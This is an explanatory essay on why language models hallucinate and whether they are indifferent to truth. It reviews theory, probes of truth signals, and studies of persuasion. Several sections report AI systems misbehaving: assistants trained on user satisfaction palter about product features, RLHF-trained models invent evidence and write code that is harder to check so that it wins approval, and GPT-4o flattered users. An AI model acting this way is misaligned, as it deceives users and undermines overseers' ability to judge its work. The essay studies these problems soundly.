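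Guo and Li argue that even a model with billions of adjustable numbers can run short of memory, because random facts compete for space with grammar and reasoning, which help to predict far more of the text. They found the pattern they had predicted in small models that they trained on random strings, and in larger ones that they trained further on ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Real titles are less random than ISBNs, so the theory doesn't fit invented references exactly. But a model that recognises real titles imperfectly could easily accept an invented one that resembles them.

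Models also learn some falsehoods directly from their training text. The false claim that bread stays soft longer in the fridge may appear there thousands of times, and a model can learn it just as it learns Einstein's birthday. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text to show that models would still make errors, and they expect the errors in real text to lead to more.

### Can a model avoid these errors by abstaining?

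The bound limits only models with a small δ. People usually call a forecaster calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she says the chance is 70%. δ is a weaker measure of calibration that compares a model's output with its training text at a single probability threshold. If strings above the threshold made up 40% of the training text but only 30% of the model's output, raising all their probabilities a little would improve the model's score, so pretraining tends to make δ small.

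A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never make an error, but it would be badly calibrated, because its entire output would be a phrase that is rare in the training text. Its δ would be close to 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful system, which answers what it can with a calculator and a database of answers and says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

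Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough, according to the *Nature* paper. A text in which somebody admits to not knowing a date doesn't show the model which dates are missing from its own training. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but developers also want high scores on tests, most of which give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer.

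Models differ widely in how reliably they abstain when they don't know an answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test of 57 models on 200 invented microbe names. The instructions allowed models to answer "NA" for an unknown species. The best model, GPT-5 nano, invented an answer for 0.5% of the names, and the worst, a small Llama model, did so for 92%.

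Guo and Li's work suggests why abstaining is difficult. To answer only when it knows, a model must distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't, which also takes memory. If falsehoods and facts have the same confidence scores, no cutoff can separate them. Raising the cutoff may stop some falsehoods, but the model will also refuse questions it could have answered. OpenAI is right that a model can avoid hallucination by abstaining, but getting it to abstain at the right times is much harder than getting it to abstain often.

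### Can a model say something new and true?

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that building an uncalibrated model isn't enough to escape the bound, even though the bound depends on calibration. They use a framework that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024 and look at how often a model produces statements that were not in its training data, which they call its innovation rate.

Suppose that at most a million of the billion statements a model hasn't seen are facts. If every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact, each has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. When the model produces unseen statements, they will then be false at least 99.9% of the time on average, whether it spreads its guesses over many statements or always picks the same one. If 10% of its output is new, about 10% of its output is false. A larger training set doesn't remove the problem as long as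 the model keeps producing new statements.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. That is reasonable for telephone numbers but not for sums. A model that has learned to add can correctly write 48,213 + 7,906 = 56,119 even if nobody has written it down before. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by seeing them, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. It also reports that simulations by Miao and Kearns confirmed the predicted link between novelty in the training data and hallucination.

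Das and Srivastava acknowledge that their framework treats a text as true only if it belongs to the source. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia doesn't contain. They tested the theory on very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and found that the rate of new output closely tracked the rate of hallucination. But they counted a text as a hallucination if it didn't look like a review, so the experiment provides little evidence about false statements of fact. Das and Srivastava also note that feedback on a model's answers may reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

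In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan started another branch of theory, which gives a more hopeful answer. In their model, an algorithm sees correct strings from an unknown language one at a time, and after each one it must produce a correct string it hasn't seen. Suppose the strings are numbers and the examples so far are 4, 8 and 12. The rule might be "even numbers" or "multiples of four". The algorithm can safely produce 16, which fits both rules, but 6 would be wrong if the rule is "multiples of four". They proved that if the possible languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if there are infinitely many, some algorithm will eventually stop making mistakes.

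The new strings can be correct here because the examples give information about the rest of the language, whereas one person's birthday gives no information about another's. However, a cautious algorithm can leave out many correct strings. If the language is the even numbers, an algorithm that only names multiples of four will never be wrong, but it will miss half of them.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study algorithms that may keep making mistakes forever, but only at a limited rate. For example, an algorithm that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on never stops making mistakes, but the share of steps at which it errs falls towards zero. They prove that for some collections of languages, no algorithm can eventually stop making mistakes, but one can make its error rate fall towards zero. They also prove that for any rate above zero, such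 as 10%, there is a collection for which that is the lowest error rate an algorithm can achieve. They find a similar hierarchy when they also measure how much of the language the algorithm covers.

These results show that a minimum rate of error can be built into a learning problem, but they don't show that language models face one. All the collections that separate one error rate from another are uncountable, meaning that their languages can't all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A collection of languages that finite computer programs can describe is always countable, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem applies to it and mistakes can in principle stop. But the theorem sets no limit on how long that takes, so it doesn't guarantee a user a correct answer today.

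### Is next-word prediction to blame?

Popular explanations of hallucination usually start with how models produce text. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* describes models as predicting plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, goes further and argues that hallucinations will persist as long as models work by predicting the next token (a word or part of one).

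In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues disagree. Their proof needs a model that gives probabilities to whole strings, and it doesn't matter how the model arrives at them. Anyone can rewrite the probability of a sentence as a chain of next-word probabilities:

P(w₁w₂w₃) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁w₂)

A system that composed whole sentences at once would therefore face the same bound. They also point out that people speak one word at a time.

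"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model can use only the words "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time. Modern models can use the whole sentence and seldom make this mistake. Both kinds of model predict the next word, so next-word prediction can't explain the difference.

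The *Nature* version gives next-word prediction a larger role. In it, Kalai and colleagues discuss "calibrated next-word predictors" and argue that pretraining on the next word creates pressure towards hallucination. The bound is unchanged, and the two accounts are compatible, because next-word prediction is how developers fit a model to a body of text, and the pressure comes from the fitting. So the popular explanation is right that pretraining rewards a model for matching text, whether or not what it later writes is true. Shao's prediction doesn't follow, however, because a model can also say "I don't know" one word at a time.

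### What search and reasoning change

Reasoning helps when a model has the information it needs but handles it badly. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Models process text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one D.

A model can't work out a birthday it never saw by reasoning, but it can detect that it is guessing by comparing several of its answers. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this with four reasoning models on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they agreed and abstained if they didn't. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, and its correct ones from 49% to 42%. The improvement was smallest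 for Claude Opus 4.5, whose wrong answers fell from about 30% to 20%.

Wrong guesses seldom agree by chance, just as false reports from Lewis's independent witnesses seldom do. But a model that has learned a common misconception will probably repeat it and so pass a check for agreement.

Search helps more with arbitrary facts. A model that can look up an obituary doesn't need to have memorised it, even if the date appears only once. Guo and Li's theory predicts this benefit, because the limit on the model's memory matters much less when it can look things up. But what it finds may be wrong. Shao reports that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which summarises search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Search also fails when nobody has published the answer, as with most people's birthdays, and the model must then still decide whether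 to guess.

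## Are language models indifferent to the truth?

In *On Bullshit*, an essay first published in 1986, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech whose speaker doesn't care whether it is true. He remarked that nobody can avoid it when they have to talk about things they don't understand. A language model that guesses when it lacks an answer is in a similar position.

Suppose someone buying a flat asks the estate agent whether the street is quiet at night. An honest agent who once slept well there may say yes and be mistaken. A lying agent knows about the nightclub next door and says yes to hide it. A bullshitting agent says yes without having any idea whether it's true, because that answer helps sell the flat.

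A liar has to think he knows the truth, or he couldn't steer anyone away from it. A bullshitter doesn't need to know it, and what he says may well be true. If the street happens to be quiet, the agent's answer is correct but still bullshit. Frankfurt compared bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be a perfect copy and is wrong only in how it was made. He thought bullshit was a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because a liar still keeps track of the facts, while a bullshitter may lose the habit of doing so.

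The essay is less clear about whether bullshit has to deceive anyone. Frankfurt writes that a bullshitter always hides what he is up to, by pretending to inform people when his real interest lies elsewhere. But one of his own main examples doesn't fit this, because the speaker was hardly trying to deceive her listener. Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge, told him after having her tonsils out that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted and answered that she didn't know what such a dog feels. Frankfurt takes him to mean that she hadn't bothered to consider whether her description was accurate.

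Critics have also doubted that bullshit requires indifference to the truth. Many people would call it bullshit if a minister answered an awkward question with statistics about something else, even if he had checked every figure.

### Is ChatGPT a bullshitter?

In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, even when it is true. They dealt with the problem of deception by distinguishing hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, from soft bullshit, which involves no such intention. Pascal's remark would be soft bullshit, and the estate agent's answer would be hard bullshit.

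"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues confidently that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they are to write like a person, as its makers designed it to do. A rock has no interest in the truth either, but ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like statements of fact. The paper is less certain that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. It argues that ChatGPT's function is to seem like a normal partner in a conversation, so if a function can count as an intention, ChatGPT is intended to mislead people about what it is. The paper concedes that this argument depends on disputed views about minds.

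Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, replied in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025) and in a shorter article, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025). He argues that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit doesn't work without an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a play is indifferent to whether his lines are true, but he isn't bullshitting. This is a good objection to the definition of soft bullshit, though a small change to the definition might answer it. Everyone knows the actor isn't asserting his lines, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT for the date of a battle takes the reply as a statement of fact. Frankfurt makes a similar exception for bull sessions, in which friends try out opinions without anyone assuming they mean them.

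Routledge also compares a language model to a compass. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but people can use it to find north. Likewise, a model that completes "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" with the most probable word produces a true sentence.

Calling a language model "indifferent to the truth" can mean that it doesn't care about the truth or that its answers don't depend on the truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater have a strong case that ChatGPT is indifferent in the first sense. But a thermometer doesn't care about the temperature either, and people trust it because its reading depends on the temperature. For a user, it matters more whether a model's answers depend on the facts, so that different facts would have led to different answers. This dependence comes in degrees, and researchers can measure it.

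Compasses also go wrong in a similar way to models. The needle points to magnetic north, which is close to true north in most places where people live but can be far from it in the Arctic. A model follows what people have written, which is a much better guide to Shakespeare's plays than to a little-known chemist's birthday.

The Glasgow argument also relies heavily on pretraining, but in post-training, developers now reward many answers for being correct. "Designed to sound like a person" is therefore an incomplete description of the system's purpose, although this training doesn't give a model a conscience.

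### The feeling of knowing

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) warn of a broader problem they call "epistemia," in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating evidence and people feel they know something without having done the work of judging it. A chatbot merges its sources into one fluent answer, so readers can't compare separate documents as they could with a search engine's results.

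Quattrociocchi and colleagues trace the problem to seven differences between people and models. People start from perception and social life and interpret whole situations, while models start from text and split it into tokens. The authors argue that people also draw on experience, have goals, reason about causes, notice their own uncertainty and act on values, and that models do none of these things. They compare a model's writing to a random walk through a network of words, and say that nothing inside the model separates true continuations from false ones. They conclude that epistemia would persist even if every answer were accurate.

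This claim is partly right about readers, because people do accept finished answers without weighing the evidence. But they do the same with encyclopaedias and doctors, usually with good reason, because these sources are seldom wrong. Whether skipping this judgment does any harm therefore depends a great deal on how often the source is wrong, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues say is beside the point.

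Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further than the evidence when they write that people can refrain from judging but "LLMs must predict". A model can abstain, as GPT-5 nano did for almost all the invented microbes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that phrases such as "I don't know" are only words and don't express any internal signal of confidence. Researchers can check this by looking inside models.

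Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but think it rests on an unfair comparison between a human who has books, colleagues, instruments and institutions and a model working alone. People without that support also express too much confidence and see causes where there are only correlations. Science is reliable largely because others repeat experiments and criticise results. Telescopes don't perceive and databases don't remember, but both help people gain knowledge because people have procedures for using and checking them. Cabitza and Colombo would therefore judge the whole practice in which people use a model.

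They call one of the dangers "eikotic closure", which means presenting a plausible continuation as if it were the result of an inquiry. The name recalls *eikos*, the Greek word for the "probable" that Tisias taught his pupils to prefer to the truth. Their correction seems fair, but the danger remains because the practice around a chatbot is often one person reading one answer in a hurry.

### Word patterns or meaning?

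If models only tracked which words tend to occur together, their answers could depend on the facts only by luck. People often mean something close to this when they call a model a "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong version of the idea in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* by describing invented languages to models without giving examples. They chose rules for which familiar word patterns would lead away from the right answer.

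Zimmerman and colleagues ran four models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and collected 50 outputs from each for every rule. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. Familiar patterns still strongly influenced the outputs, and results varied widely between models. The researchers claim only that models can sometimes use the meaning of an instruction, not that they understand it as a person would.

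Their experiment was necessary because different processes can produce the same plausible output. A model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France may have used a memorised phrase or something more like a concept. So neither a fluent answer nor a false one proves whether a model understands or only matches words.

The result weakens the case that models handle only surface patterns. It is less informative about their regard for truth, because the rules of an invented language are instructions, not facts about the world. A model could also understand language and still be indifferent to truth, as a con artist can.

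### Signals of truth inside a model

Researchers look for a model's knowledge of the truth with probes, simple programs trained to read one piece of information from the model's activations. Many probes use a true/false direction like the one in the study by Bertolazzi and colleagues, but are trained to find it from statements the researchers know to be true or false. If a probe trained on statements about one subject also works on another, it has probably found something more general than the first subject's vocabulary.

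Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported directions of this kind in 2023. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with what a program could achieve from the wording alone. Marks and Tegmark trained one probe on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested it on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. The probe was right 97% of the time, while a program that saw only the wording scored 49%, no better than chance.

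A probe trained only on "larger than" statements did much worse on "smaller than" statements, scoring 7% in one model and 55% in a bigger one. A score of 7% is far below chance, so the probe had found a real pattern, but the wrong one. It had probably learned to recognise when the first number was bigger, which makes "sixty is larger than fifty" true but "sixty is smaller than fifty" false. The probe that did well on Spanish had been trained on both kinds of statement, so this shortcut couldn't have helped it.

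Later work has also found that the signal survives some changes but not others. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes evidence from Bürger and colleagues (2024) that a slightly more complex signal survives negation, and from Haller and colleagues (2025) that small changes in wording can disrupt probes. In the paper's own tests on medical questions, the signal largely survived a change in the style of language, but negation and a different collection of texts caused real failures.

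The signal also depends on where and how researchers look for it. Models process text in a series of layers, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that early layers seem to reflect superficial features of a statement. Telling the model to judge whether the statement is correct changes the signal and can make it more general. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites research in which probes worked on similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but failed on very different ones. The researchers concluded that models have several notions of truthfulness.

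These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing inside a model separates true statements from false ones, but they don't show that models represent truth itself. Most of the statements in such tests are textbook facts, so a probe that detected what people usually write would do just as well. As with the study by Bertolazzi and colleagues, researchers could distinguish truth from what people usually write only by testing common misconceptions.

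Calibration is a second sign that models have information about their own accuracy. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions with how often it was right. The average gap was less than 1 percentage point. Post-training, which turned the model into a usable assistant, increased the gap to about 7 points.

So the pretrained model did have a good signal of confidence. But calibration alone doesn't require knowledge, since a student who knows nothing and gives each of four options a 25% chance is perfectly calibrated. GPT-4 did much better than that, but on multiple-choice questions. Its accurate probabilities also didn't guarantee that it would express doubt when talking to a user.

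### Comparing beliefs with claims

Someone who knows the truth can still ignore it. To find out whether a model does, we have to compare what it claims with what it would answer if asked directly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, devised a Bullshit Index for this purpose. For each statement they record the model's belief, p, which is the probability it gives to the statement when they ask about it in a separate question. They also record its claim, y, which is 1 if it tells a user that the statement is true and 0 if it says that it is false. The index is

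BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. μ₁ is the average belief in the statements that the model claims are true, and μ₀ is the average belief in those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and q is the share of statements that the model claims are true.

Suppose three models all have the same beliefs about four statements but make different claims:

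| Belief that the statement is true | Sincere model's claim | Lying model's claim | Indifferent model's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | True | False | True |
| 80% | True | False | False |
| 20% | False | True | False |
| 10% | False | True | True |
| **Correlation** | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| **Bullshit Index** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The index doesn't depend on the sign of the correlation, so lying scores as low as sincerity. This fits Frankfurt's view that liars and honest people both respond to the facts. The index also doesn't depend on whether the beliefs are correct, so an honest mistake doesn't count as bullshit. However, it is undefined for a model that says "true" to everything, because there are no "false" claims to average, even though such a model may be completely indifferent to the truth.

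Liang and colleagues applied the index to a simulated online shop. A customer who could see the prices of three products asked an assistant for one with a particular feature, such as a filter in a vacuum cleaner. The assistant had a private list of what each product offered. The researchers created 3,600 scenarios by editing this list so that the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it. They compared two small models from Meta, Llama-3-8b and Llama-2-7b, before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

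| The assistant's list | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Doesn't say | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

Training made the assistant's "yes" far less informative. If half the products had the feature, a "yes" from Llama-3-8b would have been right 88% of the time before training and 59% of the time afterwards, compared with 50% for a customer choosing without advice. The statistical association between the list and the claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

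After training, the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355), which means that the assistant's claims matched its beliefs less closely. The beliefs themselves seem to have lost little accuracy. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. It claimed that features were present much more often, even when its own belief in them was low.

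"Belief" here means the probability of the first token of the model's reply to a multiple-choice question. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. For the shop, the question offered only "yes" and "no", even when the list didn't contain the answer. The prompt usually did contain the answer, which makes the result more striking in one way, but it also means the test measured how the model reported information it had just received, not how it recalled facts from training.

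### Misleading without false statements

Liang and colleagues also looked for four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", claims without evidence, and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. In one scenario, a customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The assistant's list included a $302 model with a HEPA filter and a $268 model with no filter type given. Before training, the assistant recommended the $302 model. Afterwards, it recommended the $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", without mentioning that the $302 model definitely did.

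All four kinds became more common in the shop after training, even though more than 80% of replies now received the top satisfaction rating. Paltering rose by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. Paltering also became more harmful. Liang and colleagues estimated that the loss associated with it, based on the value of what customers ended up choosing, grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss associated with unverified claims hardly changed. The increases were much smaller, about 4% to 10%, on two other sets of tests, one covering advice from 100 kinds of assistant and the other covering political questions.

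These results are weaker than those about false claims, because people disagree about what counts as misleading. When 1,200 participants judged a sample of replies, their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest for weasel words. The researchers used another language model as the judge, and it matched the majority of participants on 70% to 90% of the sample, and every time at least 80% of them agreed. In a second study, 300 people saw the judge's reasons and usually accepted its verdicts, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons probably influenced them.

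Some of the language that counts as bullshit by these definitions may also be appropriate. In replies about politics, the most common kind was weasel words, such as "some experts believe". A model can use such phrases to dodge a question, but they are also accurate when experts disagree.

Changing the instructions given to ordinary commercial models had mixed effects. Adding a conflict of interest between the user and an institution increased all four kinds of misleading language. Asking models to reason before answering consistently increased empty rhetoric and paltering, but in tests by Bertolazzi and colleagues it made models much better at judging valid arguments. This may be because a logic problem has a right answer to work out, whereas an assistant selling something can also use the reasoning to improve its pitch.

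Liang and colleagues report index scores of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, which look alarming. The correlations they print beside these scores are ten times too large to match them, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. More seriously, they used only cases in which the product had a known flaw, and recorded whether the assistant disclosed it. If a model firmly believed that every flaw existed, its beliefs would barely vary, and the index would be close to 1 even if the model disclosed most of the flaws. The shop experiment is better evidence because the facts varied from case to case.

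### More convincing but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had already found a similar problem with human judges. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write computer programs. The question-answering model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. One version got its reward from a model of how people judge such arguments, and another from a general model of which chatbot replies people prefer. The programming model's reward depended only on the two simplest tests for each problem, because the researchers had noticed that people usually check programs with a few easy cases.

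The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, with a bonus for correct judgments. Approval training barely improved the accuracy of the outputs, but it made people more likely to accept them, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points for the two question-answering versions and 14.3 points for programming.

People also became worse at spotting mistakes. With the reward based on judging arguments, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. With the general reward, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, and for programs it rose by 18.3 percentage points. The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

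The judges had only three minutes for a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens, too little time to read it carefully, and ten minutes for a program. They would probably have caught more errors with more time, but many of the people whose ratings developers use are also in a hurry, so the conditions were fairly realistic. A bigger limitation today is that both models dated from 2023 and had only about 7 billion parameters.

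Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did no better than chance on their own models. Perhaps a model that has drifted into misleading people doesn't have the same internal signal as one trained to do so on purpose, just as a bullshitter, unlike a liar, doesn't need to know that what he says is false. The probe may also have learned something specific to the first model.

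### Flattery

Flattery is the form of approval-seeking that users are most likely to notice. Researchers call it sycophancy, which includes agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion as well as praising poor work. Raters and ordinary users encourage it when they prefer replies that agree with them.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because it flattered people so much. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened another reward that had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in tests with users, although some of the company's expert testers felt it seemed slightly off.

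Models from other companies flatter users too. Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated flattering replies as better and trusted them more. These findings don't directly measure accuracy, because endorsing someone's conduct isn't always a false statement of fact. But they do mean that developers who rely on users' ratings will keep rewarding flattery unless they correct for it.

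Developers can correct for it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of flattering replies in its tests had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. With web search, GPT-5's answers were also about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. The second figure compares two whole systems, so we can't attribute all of that improvement to post-training.

Other studies isolate the effect of post-training better. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. On tasks that called for using only the supplied text, it invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the pretrained GPT-3. But the improvement didn't come from training on human approval, because a version that had only learned to imitate answers written by people invented less than the version that was then trained on approval.

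In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues trained a Llama model to favor factual accuracy. They had it write several answers to each request, scored the answers by how many of their claims a reference text supported, and trained it to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Its biographies contained 58% fewer errors than those of Meta's chat version of the same model, which had ordinary training on human approval.

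A reference text isn't available for everything, so Liang and several of the same colleagues tried changing when the ratings are given. In another 2025 study, simulated customers rated the assistant after learning what they had bought, instead of right after the conversation. Models trained on these later ratings helped people make better choices than models trained on immediate ratings, and also left them more satisfied.

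## Can people tell when persuasive text is inaccurate?

The people who judged answers for Wen and colleagues knew that some were wrong, and they earned more for spotting them. Someone listening to an argument about housing policy has no such incentive, and is probably thinking about whether she agrees rather than checking each figure. Researchers from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, have run two large studies of persuasive conversations with language models. They measured how far the models changed people's minds and how many of the models' claims were true.

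### Checking the facts in a persuasive conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. They used 19 language models and 707 political issues, and told each model which position to argue for. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100. A control group gave the same ratings without a persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the average final rating of participants who talked to a model minus that of the control group.

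To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out every checkable claim, 466,769 in all. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

This means one model was scoring other models' messages, and sometimes its own. Two professional fact-checkers also scored 198 messages, and their scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's, where 1 is a perfect match. That is reassuring, but the researchers deliberately chose messages ranging from very inaccurate to very accurate, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The method also checks claims one at a time, so a model that misled people with carefully chosen true statements, as the shop assistant did with the vacuum cleaners, could get full marks.

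### More facts, and more of them wrong

The models received one of eight instructions at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points. Those told to present plenty of high-quality facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, the most of any instruction. Some techniques from research on persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well than simply telling the models to be persuasive.

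The best instruction asked for high-quality facts, but it made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. The table shows the share of these models' claims that were accurate.

| Model | Told to use facts and evidence | Given another instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. With that instruction, a typical conversation therefore contained roughly 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate without it. Listeners heard more of both, with no indication of which claims were accurate.

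Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, given the language model, instruction and training involved. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. They therefore contained between six and seven inaccurate claims each, compared with about one in the average conversation.

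In one of the training methods, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would persuade the listener most. With Meta's Llama models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The drop in accuracy was larger between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released seven months apart. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower.

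More persuasive models aren't always less accurate, though. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training the Llama models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations made their claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate and had no clear effect on persuasion.

### Do the false claims do the persuading?

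False claims could have made the models more persuasive, because an invented statistic can fit an argument better than any real one. To test this, the researchers told one large Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts, but its estimated persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers took this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of whatever makes a model persuasive rather than the cause.

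This was a weak test because the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, which is one extra false claim in every two conversations of 20 claims each. Even if fabricated claims were twice as persuasive as real ones, the experiment would have had little chance of detecting the difference.

The researchers' second piece of evidence is better. They compared all the conditions in their experiments and found that those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims. If the total stays the same, one more false claim means one fewer true claim, so the comparison suggests that swapping true claims for false ones made no detectable difference. The false claims may have persuaded people just as well as the true ones did, rather than having no effect.

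A model seems able to persuade without falsehoods, but it does need to make many claims, and asking for that many may lower accuracy. A model that has to produce 25 facts about British housing policy will soon run out of well-known ones and turn to details that were rare in its training text, which it is more likely to guess.

### Models against champion debaters

The second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with people in 18,978 conversations, without telling participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

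The human debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people, including members of the public, and none was higher than the models' average, so a few weak debaters don't explain the gap.

The researchers then invited the debaters back, and 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which may have been chance. The models were still 4.1 points more persuasive.

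A debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while a model wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the gap between the models and the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

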